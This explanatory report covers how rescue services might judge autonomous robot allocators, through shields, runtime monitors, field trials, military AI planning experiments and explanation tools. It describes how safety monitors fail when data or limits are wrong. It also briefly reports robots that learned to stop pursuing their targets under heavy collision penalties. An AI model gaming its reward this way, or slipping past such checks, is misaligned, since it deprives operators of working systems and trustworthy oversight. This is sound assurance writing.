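ElSayed-Aly and colleagues trained pairs of simulated robots to cross four maps without colliding. They tried a single shield for both robots, then several shields that each guarded part of the map. These are the average numbers of steps the robots took to reach their targets after training:

| Map | No shield | Single shield | Several shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
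| Pentagon | 11.0 | 12.1 | 13.2 |
| MIT | 42.9 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| SUNY | 14.0 | 12.0 | 14.0 |

Robots without a shield had some collisions on every map, and shielded robots had none. Shields slowed the robots most clearly on the Pentagon map, where journeys took 10% longer with the single shield and 20% longer with several. On the other maps, the single shield made journeys shorter, perhaps because the robots wasted less of their training on collisions. The experiment covered movement, so the effect on an allocator's performance could be quite different.

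The researchers also could not build a single shield for more than two robots on these maps, because there were too many states. With several shields, they could protect four robots in another simulation. In the harder of that simulation's two tests, the shielded robots never collided in 20,000 training missions, while the unshielded robots collided about 14,400 times but earned higher rewards.

Raising the penalty for collisions was a poor substitute. With one learning method, heavier penalties made journeys longer without reliably preventing collisions, and on two maps the robots learned to stop trying to reach their targets.

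Developers also have to decide whether to train the policy with the shield in place. A policy trained without a shield may learn a strategy that the shield later keeps interrupting. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* found that adding the shield after training can therefore reduce performance more than training with it. But a policy trained with a shield may never learn to avoid danger by itself. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), policies trained with a shield broke more safety rules when it was removed than policies trained without one. A rescue service that trains its allocator with a shield should therefore not let the allocator give orders when the shield is off.

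### Whether a small checker deserves more trust

The argument for this design is that a small verified checker is easier to trust than a large learned policy. For the clinic limit, the check is a single comparison, and an engineer can prove that the program makes it correctly. The proof still holds after the policy is retrained because the checker doesn't depend on the policy's weights. It also holds in a flood unlike any the policy was trained on, provided that the checker's data and model are still right.

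This is a good argument, but it applies only to the limits. In the flood, the monitor would accept both the worst permitted assignment, which takes 73 minutes, and the one that takes 50.

The monitor can approve a bad assignment if the system's data is wrong. If nobody has entered the mud into the system, its table still lists 18 minutes for the ground vehicle to reach the clinic. The monitor approves the old assignment, and the medicine arrives at 21 minutes. By the time the vehicle's slow progress reveals the mistake, it has the medicine on board and the drone is on its way to the levee.

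A safety margin would help. If the monitor required a predicted arrival within 17 minutes, it would give the medicine to the drone, which arrives in 15. But on a day without mud, the same margin would make the monitor replace the 42-minute plan with one that takes 47. A separate source of travel times might be better, because a monitor that uses the same wrong table as the policy repeats the policy's mistake, however well engineers have verified the monitor.

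A monitor can make a plan worse if nobody has entered a limit that matters. The permitted assignment gives the medicine to the drone. Suppose the box is too heavy for the drone, but nobody entered a weight limit. The monitor has then replaced a delivery that would have been one minute late with one that can't happen. The small checker can't detect this problem, and it caused the failure by rejecting the old plan.

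If the monitor restarts the time limit with each new assignment, a series of permitted assignments can take longer than the limit in total. Suppose the limit is 20 minutes. The drone sets off for the clinic, but after 8 minutes the allocator diverts it to look for a missing child and sends the boat to the clinic with a second box of medicine. The boat needs 20 minutes, so the monitor approves the new assignment, and the medicine arrives 28 minutes after the original order.

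A small checker can work well here because it only has to start a clock at the first order and keep it running. After 8 minutes, 12 remain, so it would reject the boat. A levee inspection that slips by three minutes every time the plan changes is harder to catch, unless somebody has set a limit on the total delay.

The system with several shields tells a robot to stay where it is when its chosen action is unsafe. This works on a grid, but staying put may not be a safe fallback for a drone, which can't hover forever, or a boat, which may drift.

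Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2021), in *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, modelled a drone with a more useful fallback. If its engine malfunctions, it lands, parks and sends its position to a human. The complete model had only 44 states, and the researchers proved that whenever the drone believes it has parked, it will eventually take up the task of reporting. The proof doesn't show that the belief is correct or that the message gets through.

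Sometimes every available action breaks a limit. If the boat and the drone are both out of service, only the ground vehicle can take medicine to the clinic, and it needs 21 minutes. A monitor that rejects the trip leaves the medicine at the depot, which is worse than delivering it a minute late. The commander should decide beforehand which limits the system may exceed and by how much. Engineers can calculate the shield's permitted states early to find which breakdowns would leave no safe option.

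**Lost communications.** A monitor at headquarters can't check orders for robots it can't reach. Each robot can carry its own checker, but some limits depend on what other robots are doing. Suppose the boat and the ground vehicle must not enter a flooded underpass at the same time. Without information about the other robot, each checker has to keep its own robot out, so neither robot can use the underpass.

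*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) solves this with promises that engineers verify together before the mission. If the ground vehicle's checker always keeps it out of the underpass, the boat's checker can let the boat in without the two exchanging messages. In three of the paper's six test problems, the chosen safety rules allowed no set of independent checkers. A search through as many as 12,001 combinations of promises found up to 390 that were provably safe. Where independent checkers did work, adding promises improved the robots' rewards.

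The proof assumes that the model includes everything that can happen to the robots. In the flood, the plan might rely on the drone to deliver the medicine so that the boat can stay at the school. If the drone crashes on the way and the model left out crashes, the boat stays at the school and the clinic gets no medicine. The engineers could instead have the boat leave for the clinic if it has received no message by minute 20. But if only the radio has failed, the clinic receives two deliveries and the school loses its boat.

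## Field trials and demonstrations for commanders

Before a commander relies on an allocator, she will probably want to watch it direct real robots, because real drones crash even if the engineers' model leaves crashes out. The allocator's makers will probably be glad to show her, but what she can learn depends on whether they run a trial or a demonstration.

In a trial, the testers set a pass mark beforehand, count every run, and fail the system if it falls short. The rounds of the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator contest are trials in this sense, because a firm that fails one is eliminated.

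If the commander watches a demonstration in which the flood allocator sends three robots to three sites, she learns that it can do this at least once, in that morning's river conditions. This is useful to know, because an allocator that fails in a demonstration is unlikely to succeed at night in the rain. But nobody agreed beforehand what would count as a failure, so almost any result short of losing a robot can pass for a success.

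### How an honest demonstration can mislead

Suppose the presenters close the road to the clinic ten minutes into the demonstration, and the allocator assigns the medicine delivery to the boat. If the developers have rehearsed that closure for a month, the audience may have seen something closer to a fixed plan than to quick adaptation. Letting a visitor choose which road to close would be an easy way to check whether the allocator can adapt.

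Showing only selected runs can mislead an audience as much as scripting the demonstration. If an allocator succeeds in only half its runs, a maker who films five has a 97% chance of recording at least one success (1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97). The film of that success is genuine, but the audience also needs to know how many runs the maker attempted.

People behind the scenes can also do some of the system's work. In the flood, an engineer might type in new travel times after the road closes, and the audience would think the allocator had detected the closure itself. Such help is acceptable if the maker declares it, because the rescue service would then know that it needs someone to do the same job and could hire them.

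### One operator and 174 vehicles

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran a series of large exercises under its OFFSET programme. In *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, Taranta, Seiwert and colleagues (2023) describe the fleet that their company, Northrop Grumman, built for the programme. At the last exercise, in November 2021, one user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. The company had more than 250 small vehicles and tested its system at five military ranges over four years.

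The operator did not steer 174 vehicles. She or he chose tactics for the swarm, and software broke each tactic down into simpler actions for individual vehicles. Taranta and colleagues give a formula for how many similar robots one person can handle, known as fan-out:

fan-out = (*NT* + *IT*) / *IT*

Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long the operator needs to give it new instructions. If each robot can work alone for nine minutes and needs one minute of attention, one person can handle ten robots. Taranta and colleagues cite earlier research that put the practical number at eight to twelve.

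By this formula, a person who spent a minute on each of 174 vehicles would have to leave each one alone for 173 minutes, far longer than a small drone can usually fly. Dividing the vehicles into ten groups of 17 or 18 would bring the count back to ten, if a group needed no more attention than a single robot. So the figure of 174 is mainly evidence that the software could turn one command into orders for many vehicles, and weaker evidence about how much one person can keep track of.

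*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) cites a paper by Adams, Hamell and Walker titled "Can a single human supervise a swarm of 100 heterogeneous robots?" A supervisor has to notice problems and deal with them as well as give commands. If each of 174 vehicles needed one 30-second decision an hour, the operator would have 87 minutes of work every hour. Unanswered requests would pile up, but visitors might see nothing wrong because the vehicles would still launch and move about.

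Even when the average load is lighter, requests can pile up. If ten vehicles lose their link at the same time and all need a decision, the last one waits four and a half minutes. A trial of one-person control should therefore record how long requests wait, how many alerts the operator misses, and how many vehicles are doing useful work at any moment. It should also count the people who launch, repair and retrieve the vehicles, since the rescue service would have to employ them too.

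OFFSET's other large fleet, CCAST, had trouble with its network because its robots communicated through fixed access points. Two neighbours could exchange messages only if both had a working link to an access point. In built-up areas they often might not, which raised the risk of collisions. Northrop Grumman's vehicles could relay messages directly to each other. Taranta and colleagues, who describe CCAST's problem, were competitors of the CCAST team, but they attribute the finding to that team's own study.

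### People and software planning side by side

The US Air Force has compared AI tools with human staff in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The tools generate courses of action, or candidate plans, for people to choose from. They don't command robots, but matching aircraft and weapons to targets is much like matching vehicles to flooded sites.

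| Experiment | Human staff | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans viable | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best tool |

#### DASH 2

Six companies and an Air Force team had two weeks to build tools for choosing the best weapon against a known target. Major General Robert Claude gave reporters the times in the table, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the tools were about 400 times faster per plan than humans. But Claude said that some of the tools' plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of a tool that picks a weapon with an infrared sensor without considering that the sky is cloudy.

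The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) is more positive and reports that the tools were about as accurate as people. Both accounts could be right if the human staff also wrote unworkable plans.

The 400-fold figure leaves out the time it takes to find the faulty plans. If an officer needs a minute to check each of the ten, the job takes about ten minutes, and the tools are about five times faster per plan instead of 400, assuming the human planners checked their own work as they went. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At a minute each, checking one company's solutions would take more than 100 hours. And an officer who doesn't know how infrared sensors behave in cloud could spend an hour on the faulty plan and still approve it.

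#### DASH 3

The September experiment had the most striking result. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force press release by Henley, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the plans people wrote. The organisers also saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, gave reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave participants problems outside their usual training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background beforehand, but people tended to forget it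 under stress, while the best tools retained it.

The 97% reflects both the winning tool and its developers' preparation. They put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into something the software could use. A rescue service would need people to do the same before each flood, perhaps while the water was rising.

The 97% is also the score of the best of several tools, and the top score in a group is usually partly luck, as when developers report only the best of twenty retrained versions. Luck can't plausibly explain the whole gap between 97% and 48%, but a buyer should test the winning tool again on new problems before believing the 97%.

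The September experiment did little to settle the doubts about weather. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so people introduced closed airfields and delays by hand. A tool that had ignored clouds in July might therefore have done well in September even if it still ignored them.

Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's process for producing a plan that units can carry out.

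#### Combining the tools

In May 2026, the Air Force ran a larger experiment in which three tools from different teams worked in sequence. The first identified what was out there, the second matched it with available forces, and the third wrote courses of action. One officer said his team completed five or six taskings in the time one used to take, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). Ohlund said that early trends showed faster decisions but that the analysis was still under way.

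Accuracy matters more in a sequence like this because errors can accumulate. If each tool is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three are right only 73% of the time. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later DASH experiment that gave companies and operators measurements immediately after each run. The release includes praise for the speed and teamwork but no figure for how many plans were viable.

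### The Navy's boats in 2025

Field trials put vessels at risk in a way that planning experiments in an office don't. The US Navy had three reported failures with autonomous boats off California in the summer of 2025 and the weeks before it, and each involved something that a planning exercise would leave out.

On 23 June, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor when the vessel's engine came on. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson cites a preliminary investigation and blames an "inadvertent command". The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a malfunction. BlackSea Technologies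 did not say whether the vessel was one of its own, though four people told Reuters that it was.

The following month, the Navy held a test meant to showcase the Pentagon's best drone boats. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix the software, another hit its side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Saronic had built one of the boats and BlackSea the other. Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, reported it on 20 August. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a mix of software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software.

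The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment to Reuters. Two people said the Defense Innovation Unit had since paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, which supplied software to control some of the boats. L3Harris would not discuss the contract but said it stood behind the safety and capability of its product.

The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) is the best-known report of an earlier failure, in May. More than a dozen boats failed in that exercise, according to TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*. A passage reproduced in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, which is hostile to Anduril, adds that the Navy was launching 30 boats that relied on the company's Lattice software. The failed boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, which made them a hazard to other vessels, and crews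 were still towing them ashore at nine the next morning. Sailors warned about safety in a follow-up report. The Navy said the exercise had been safe, and Anduril said such problems are typical of weapons development and don't point to an underlying flaw in its technology.

Nobody has claimed that an allocator sent a boat to the wrong place in any of these cases, but an allocator depends on the links that seem to have failed. If its simulator assumes that a boat told to stop will stop, even a million simulated missions won't include a collision like the one in July. In May, idling, which the software may have treated as safe, left the boats drifting in other vessels' way.

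In April, the Navy office that buys drone boats publicly praised a demonstration of software used to control BlackSea's vessels as a major step forward, Reuters reported. The later accidents show that a successful software demonstration is little assurance that the rest of the system will work. They don't prove the demonstration wrong, because it's unclear whether the same software was involved.

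Anduril spokesperson Shannon Prior, responding to Reuters about a different set of incidents, involving drones, called them isolated examples among hundreds of tests and said that failures are a natural and intentional part of testing. Her point about testing is fair, since a company that never fails a trial may be choosing easy ones. But to judge whether failures are isolated, a commander needs to know how many tests and failures there were, and how many of the tests used the version she is being offered in conditions like hers. She can then bound the failure rate as she would for simulated missions.

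### Choosing which episodes to show

An allocator may make thousands of assignments in testing, but a commander can watch only a few. Researchers have looked for ways to automatically pick clips of the most informative assignments. They call the set of clips a policy summary.

The best-known method, HIGHLIGHTS, uses the policy's action values. The value *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total future reward the policy expects if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then carries on as usual. HIGHLIGHTS scores the importance of each situation as

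*I*(*s*) = maxₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*) − minₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*),

the gap between the best and worst actions. If the gap is large, a mistake would be costly, so the situation goes into the summary.

In the flood example, each robot's assignment is a separate decision, and the value of a choice is the negative of the total minutes taken by the best plan that includes it. The table omits the minus signs, so lower numbers are better.

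| Robot | School | Clinic | Levee | Best to worst | Best to second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 42 | 50 | 58 | **16** | 8 |
| Ground vehicle | 57 | 42 | 47 | **15** | 5 |
| Drone | 50 | 47 | 42 | **8** | 5 |

HIGHLIGHTS would show the decision about the boat, then the one about the ground vehicle, and probably leave out the drone. A real summary also needs context. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) included the ten steps before and after each chosen moment, and kept the moments apart so that the clips didn't all come from one incident.

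Other researchers select critical states, in which one action is worth much more than all the others. The two methods can give different results. Suppose a robot has three choices, which lead to totals of 42, 43 and 90 minutes. HIGHLIGHTS gives this state a high score of 48, because the worst choice takes 48 minutes longer than the best. It isn't a critical state, because two of the choices are almost equally good.

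#### What people learned from the clips

*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes user studies of both methods. In the HIGHLIGHTS study, people watched clips of three Pacman-playing programs with different amounts of training. The clips helped them judge which program was better more than summaries made in other ways did. In the study of critical states, people saw moments from two Pong-playing programs, one trained for much longer than the other.

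These studies mainly concern how skilled a program seems and whether people should trust it on that basis. A rescue commander usually has a harder judgement to make. Her one allocator handles some situations well and others badly, and she has to recognise those it handles badly.

#### What the selection leaves out

HIGHLIGHTS relies on the policy's own estimates, so it can miss dangers that those estimates don't account for. In the table, the decision about the drone looks the least important. But if the medicine is again too heavy for the drone and nobody has entered this in the software, that decision determines whether the medicine is delivered at all. The policy would still estimate a difference of only five minutes, so HIGHLIGHTS would leave the clip out of the summary.

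The method also leaves out routine decisions. An allocator that wastes two minutes on every trip may lose more time over a long night than one that makes a single bad mistake, but none of those trips would stand out. Like the results of a search for failures, the clips can't show how often anything happens.

A random sample of clips would help with both problems. Researchers often use one as a comparison, as in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023), where it represents the program's typical behaviour. A commander could reasonably ask for both kinds, clearly labelled. Neither will reliably include the heavy box, so testers should add the cases where the real result differed most from the policy's prediction.

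Users can also look for episodes themselves. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) presents ASQ-IT, a tool that lets people search for the behaviour they want to see. The researchers expected it to help people find faults, because they can follow up one query with another. They designed a study to compare it with HIGHLIGHTS. A rescue commander could use such a tool to search for the situations that worry her, which the software that makes the summary has no information about. For example, she might ask for every mission in which the radio failed while a robot was at the school.

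### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when a person's reliance on a system matches how reliable it is in that situation. Commanders who accept every assignment after one impressive trial trust the allocator too much, while those who turn it off after one odd choice may trust it too little. The War Zone mentions a fighter pilot in an earlier DARPA test who switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. Whether he was right depends on how the assistant would have performed in that situation.

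Strausberger (2017), in *T&E of Autonomous Systems*, argues that testers should measure both errors. He imagines a commander with 40 autonomous vessels on 90-day submarine hunts, who needs evidence that the vessels won't collide with her own fleet or cause an international incident. He adds that people come to a test already inclined to trust or distrust machines, so testers have to allow for that when interpreting the results.

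By this standard, showing that people trust a system more after using it isn't enough. Participants' trust rose during DASH 3, and one lieutenant said this was partly because some of the output was "about 80% solutions", imperfect but a good place to start. Her reaction may have been sensible. To find out, the Air Force would have to check whether by the end she was better at spotting the flaws in the output or only more willing to accept them.

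### A demonstration that tests the audience too

A better demonstration would let the commander find out how well she can judge the allocator:

1. She chooses some of the cases, including ones she expects to be difficult. Independent testers add others, including known failures from earlier trials and simulations.
2. For each case, she sees the situation and writes down the assignment she expects.
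3. She sees the allocator's assignment and decides whether to approve it, with the same information and time she would have on a mission.
4. The testers reveal what happened when the robots carried it out, and whether the assignment was sound by a standard set beforehand.

The commander has to predict the allocator's plan before she sees it, because almost any competent plan looks obvious afterwards. If she expected the drone to go to the school and the allocator sends the boat, she has found something she doesn't understand, even if the boat is the better choice. Sometimes two plans are equally good, so a wrong prediction needn't count against her or the allocator.

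The person running the session shouldn't know which plans are faulty, since a raised eyebrow can give the answer away. The testers should also tell the commander that they deliberately included many failures. Otherwise, she may conclude that the allocator gets half its assignments wrong and refuse to use a good system.

#### Scoring the approvals

Suppose the commander sees 20 plans, ten sound and ten faulty:

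| | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plans | 9 | 1 |
| Faulty plans | 6 | 4 |

The commander approves 90% of the sound plans (her correct-approval rate) and 60% of the faulty ones (her false-approval rate). The two rates should be reported together, because a commander who approved everything would have a correct-approval rate of 100% but would also approve every faulty plan.

A single accuracy figure can hide how often a commander catches faulty plans. Suppose the allocator proposes 200 plans during a real flood, of which 190 are sound and ten are faulty. A commander who approves 90% of sound plans and 60% of faulty ones would approve 171 sound plans and six faulty ones, and reject 19 sound plans and four faulty ones. She would be right 87.5% of the time. Someone who approved every plan would be right 95% of the time but would stop no faulty plans.

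Her review catches four faulty plans but also rejects 19 sound ones. This may be worthwhile if a faulty plan could leave children in the school and replacing a rejected plan takes only a minute. If every rejection takes ten minutes to sort out, the review could do more harm than good.

Testers can use the same score to check whether a demonstration improved her judgement, provided they use new cases before and after it. If she approved six of ten faulty plans before the demonstration and only two after it, while still approving nine of ten sound ones, her trust is better calibrated. If she instead approves all ten sound plans and nine of the ten faulty ones afterwards, the demonstration has made her more confident but worse at judging plans.

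Twenty plans are too few for a precise result. With six false approvals out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for her true rate runs from about 26% to 88%. The testers could narrow it by collecting more cases over several training days.

They should also report the score separately for situations that matter. Suppose she approved one of five faulty plans from missions with a working radio and all five from missions without one. Her overall rate is still 60%, but she judges the allocator fairly well when the radio works and missed every faulty plan when it didn't. Before the next flood, she could practise on missions without a radio, or tighten the limits on what the allocator may do alone when the radio fails.

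## Explaining why one robot was chosen over another

A commander who expected the drone at the school and sees the boat heading there will want to know why. Either the allocator has found a better plan than hers or something has gone wrong, and she has to find out which while she can still change the orders. Reading everything the allocator took into account would be slow, and most of it would be the same whichever robot went, so she needs to know what would change if the drone went instead.

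*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) builds on the psychologist Denis Hilton's observation that every "why" question contains an unspoken "rather than". The alternative the questioner has in mind is called the foil, and an answer that compares it with the system's choice is a contrastive explanation. In the flood, the question "Why is the boat at the school?" has two possible foils, the drone and the ground vehicle. The chosen plan takes 42 minutes of total travel, compared with 50 for the best plan with the drone at the school and 57 for the best plan with the ground vehicle there. The software must identify which robot she had in mind before it can give a useful answer.

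### Building the answer

Schneider and colleagues built CE-MRS to answer such questions about teams of robots. The user first names a foil by asking why a certain robot is not doing a certain task. In the flood, the commander asks, "Why is the drone not at the school?"

The planner then has to complete the foil, because moving only the drone to the school would leave two robots there and none at the levee. If the drone and the boat swap places, the total is 58 minutes. If the planner may also move the ground vehicle, it can send the boat to the clinic and the ground vehicle to the levee, for a total of 50 minutes. The second plan is the fairer comparison, since the swap makes the commander's idea appear to add twice as much time as it needs to. CE-MRS works out a new schedule and new routes for the assignment the user enters, but apparently doesn't look for better jobs for the other robots,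 so its users would have to find the 50-minute plan themselves.

Next, the software checks whether the completed foil is feasible. If the commander had asked why the drone isn't carrying the medicine, and the box were too heavy for the drone, the software could give that as its whole answer.

If the foil is feasible, the software compares the two plans:

| | Boat at the school (chosen) | Drone at the school (foil) | Effect of the foil |
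|---|---|---|---|
| School | 12 minutes | 10 minutes | 2 sooner |
| Clinic | 18 minutes | 20 minutes | 2 later |
| Levee | 12 minutes | 20 minutes | 8 later |
| **Total** | **42 minutes** | **50 minutes** | **8 more** |

A large fleet would produce far more differences than anyone could read, so CE-MRS filters them. It keeps every change of assignment but drops changes in time of less than about 10%, a threshold Schneider and colleagues chose by simulating many foils. All the differences in the table would pass this filter. A 15% threshold would remove the 11% delay at the clinic, which may be what the commander cares about most. A filter should therefore account for her priorities as well as the size of each difference.

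Finally, the software uses fixed sentence templates to describe the remaining differences. For the flood, the answer might be: "The best plan with the drone at the school takes 8 more minutes of travel in total. The drone would reach the school 2 minutes sooner, but the clinic would wait 2 minutes longer and the levee 8 minutes longer." The commander can then disagree about whether reaching the school sooner is worth the delays at the clinic and the levee.

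Even the templates need care. One CE-MRS example describes a change from 45.55 to 63.4 minutes as "32% more time", but the increase is 39%. Dividing the difference by the average of the two times gives roughly 32%, but few operators would guess that. Stating the increase in minutes would be clearer.

### Whether the answers help people find errors

Schneider and colleagues tested CE-MRS with people who were checking plans that might be based on bad data. They report 22 participants from a US university, with 11 in each of two groups (though the genders they list add up to 27). Each participant reviewed six simulated rescue missions in random order. In every mission, a dump truck, two fire trucks and an ambulance had to complete seven tasks, including clearing debris, defusing a bomb and rescuing people. The robots had to set up a camp before they could rescue anyone.

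The researchers put five errors into the data for four of the missions and none into the data for the other two. Some errors concerned the robots' equipment or speeds, and others concerned what the tasks required. Participants first judged whether the plan looked correct. If they suspected a problem, they could propose foils, read the explanations and correct the data one value at a time. They carried on until they thought the data were right or gave up.

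One group got explanations from CE-MRS. The other got them from an earlier method, CMAoE, which also compares a plan with a foil but presents the result as a table of minutes gained and lost by each robot. CE-MRS showed some of the data behind the comparison as well. In one example, it listed the ambulance's speed as 40 metres per second, and a participant who knew the correct speed was 8 could fix the error. When an error in the data made the foil infeasible, CMAoE showed only a message that the foil could not run.

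| | CE-MRS | CMAoE |
|---|---|---|
| Errors resolved | 62.7% | 29.5% |
| Unnecessary corrections, on average | 1.33 | 5.24 |
| Accuracy in judging the original specification | 77.3% | 69.7% |
| Accuracy in judging the final specification | 18.2% | 22.7% |

Participants with CE-MRS fixed about three of the five errors, while the others fixed about one and a half. They fixed more of the errors in equipment and task requirements, but there was no statistically significant difference for errors in speed. Both groups received contrastive explanations, so the result mainly supports showing people the data behind the comparison. The study can't show how much the comparison itself helped because it had no group that received no explanations.

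The last row of the table is worrying. At least one error remained in 75% of the CE-MRS group's missions and in all of the CMAoE group's, apparently counting only the four missions with planted errors. If the accuracy figures cover the same missions, a participant who always answered "there are still errors" would have been right 75% of the time with CE-MRS and every time with CMAoE. Participants were mostly wrong, presumably because many stopped when they could find nothing else to fix.

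Nobody judged the same specification with and without an explanation, so the drop in accuracy from about 75% to about 20% does not show that the explanations made people less accurate. The first judgement was about the specification the researchers supplied. Four of the six supplied specifications contained errors, so somebody who suspected every one would have scored 67%. The second judgement was about the specification as the participant had left it. A specification with one remaining error is harder to judge than one with five, and a person who has just spent ten minutes repairing it has a reason to believe it is finished.

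Comparing the two groups at the end is fairer, and their accuracy at that point was similar. The people with CE-MRS had repaired far more but were no better at knowing whether they had finished. Schneider and colleagues accept this and point out that neither method was designed to judge a whole plan.

In the flood example, a good answer about one foil may leave errors undetected. The comparison between the boat and the drone uses six of the nine travel times. An operator who knows about debris on the boat's route can see that 12 minutes is wrong and correct it. But the comparison wouldn't reveal an overestimate of the drone's time to the clinic, which is one of the three times it doesn't use, so somebody still has to check those three.

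### Explaining by negotiation

When software allocates work to people, the person who objects is often the one assigned it. *'Why Didn't You Allocate This Task to Them?'* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2024) presents an allocator that answers such objections by describing how a negotiation would go.

The software has data on how burdensome each task is for each person. It simulates a negotiation in which the team members and the software take turns proposing an allocation, which the others accept or reject. After a rejection, the next in line proposes the allocation they like best among those not yet proposed. The software works backwards from the end of the negotiation to find an allocation that everyone would accept rather than hold out for something better.

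In the paper's example, two people share five tasks. The software gives the second person tasks 2 and 5. She wants only task 5, which she thinks is about as much work as the other four together. The software answers with a negotiation tree:

1. She proposes that she do only task 5, and the proposal fails.
2. The software proposes that she do tasks 4 and 5, and that fails too.
3. Her colleague proposes that she do tasks 2, 4 and 5, and everyone has to accept.

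Her objection would leave her with three tasks instead of two. The software uses the same reasoning to choose the allocation and to defend it, so Zahedi and colleagues can prove that an answer like this always exists for the objections their method covers. The proof assumes the software has everyone's costs right.

They tested the method on people in two studies. In the first, 38 students imagined being a junior cook sharing kitchen work with a chef, or a senior student dividing up a class project. In the second, 40 graduate students considered how to share the writing of a paper. Most participants accepted the allocation as fair: 84.2% for the cooking, 86.4% for the project and 55% for the paper.

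Participants who preferred another allocation chose it from a short list. In the first study, they then rated three explanations: the negotiation tree, a list of everybody's costs for every allocation, and one the researchers called vacuous, which stated only that the others would not accept the alternative and that it would not ensure good results. Participants found the tree the most convincing and the vacuous explanation the least. Judging from the statistics, each explanation received only nine ratings because so few people had objected, so this evidence is weak.

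The three explanations did not differ significantly in how understandable they were. An explanation can be easy to understand because it contains almost no information, so asking a commander whether she understood it is a weak test.

Zahedi and colleagues also simulated people who misjudged how hard tasks were for their teammates. Those who underestimated the difficulty tended to object and to need longer explanations, while those who overestimated it had no reason to object. In the flood, if the commander wrongly believes that the drone needs half an hour to reach the school, she won't ask why it isn't there, and her silence will look like agreement.

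The robots' owners may care which jobs their machines get, although the robots themselves have no preference. If the fire service owns the boat and the coastguard owns the drone, either may want to know why its own machine got the dangerous job. A negotiation tree might help them settle the question, though it would be a strange way to explain a plan if only the robots were involved.

### When a learned policy makes the choice

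CE-MRS and negotiation trees compare plans using written objectives. A learned policy chooses without evaluating a written objective, and its probabilities show which task it ranks highest, but not why.

The developers wrote a reward for training, and software can use it to score both plans. The scores can show that the chosen plan is good, but not that the policy chose it for that reason. If the plan is bad, they don't explain the choice at all.

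The software also has to simulate the foil. It overrides the policy's choice, lets the policy make the decisions that follow, and compares the results. *TalkToAgent* (2025) describes a system that answers "why not" questions in roughly this way, by comparing future conditions and rewards. For vaguer foils, such as a more conservative way of acting, the system generates code for a new policy, but that policy may not be conservative in the sense the questioner meant.

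A simulated foil can make the commander's idea look worse than it is. Suppose the software forces the drone to go to the school and the policy then assigns the other two robots. If it sends the boat to the clinic and the ground vehicle to the levee, the total is 50 minutes. But the policy may have been trained on few missions that began with the drone at the school. If it swaps those two assignments as a result, the total is 58 minutes. The explanation would then attribute the extra 8 minutes to the commander's choice, although the policy's later assignments caused them.

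One simulated run is rarely enough either. Suppose that, in missions with random storms, the foil takes 8 minutes longer than the chosen plan on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 25 minutes across missions. After 100 pairs of runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 3 to 13 minutes, so the chosen plan is probably better. After ten pairs, it is about −10 to 26 minutes, and the software should report to her that the result is inconclusive.

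#### Summaries and answers from many missions

Another approach is to record what a policy does over many simulated missions and look for patterns. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) uses this approach to explain policies that control several robots together. In its example, a drone and two ground vehicles had to rescue a victim, clear an obstacle and put out a fire. The software reduced the recorded behaviour to 63 situations and 577 transitions between them, then found the most probable path from start to finish. In the resulting summary, the drone and one ground vehicle rescue the victim, then the two ground vehicles clear the obstacle, and finally the drone fights the fire.

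The software can also answer questions about when robots do something, why they don't do it in a given situation, and what they do under given conditions. For a "why not" question, it looks for the smallest set of conditions that separates the situation the user asks about from those in which the robots did act. A filter removes conditions unrelated to the task, so an answer about the victim doesn't mention the fire.

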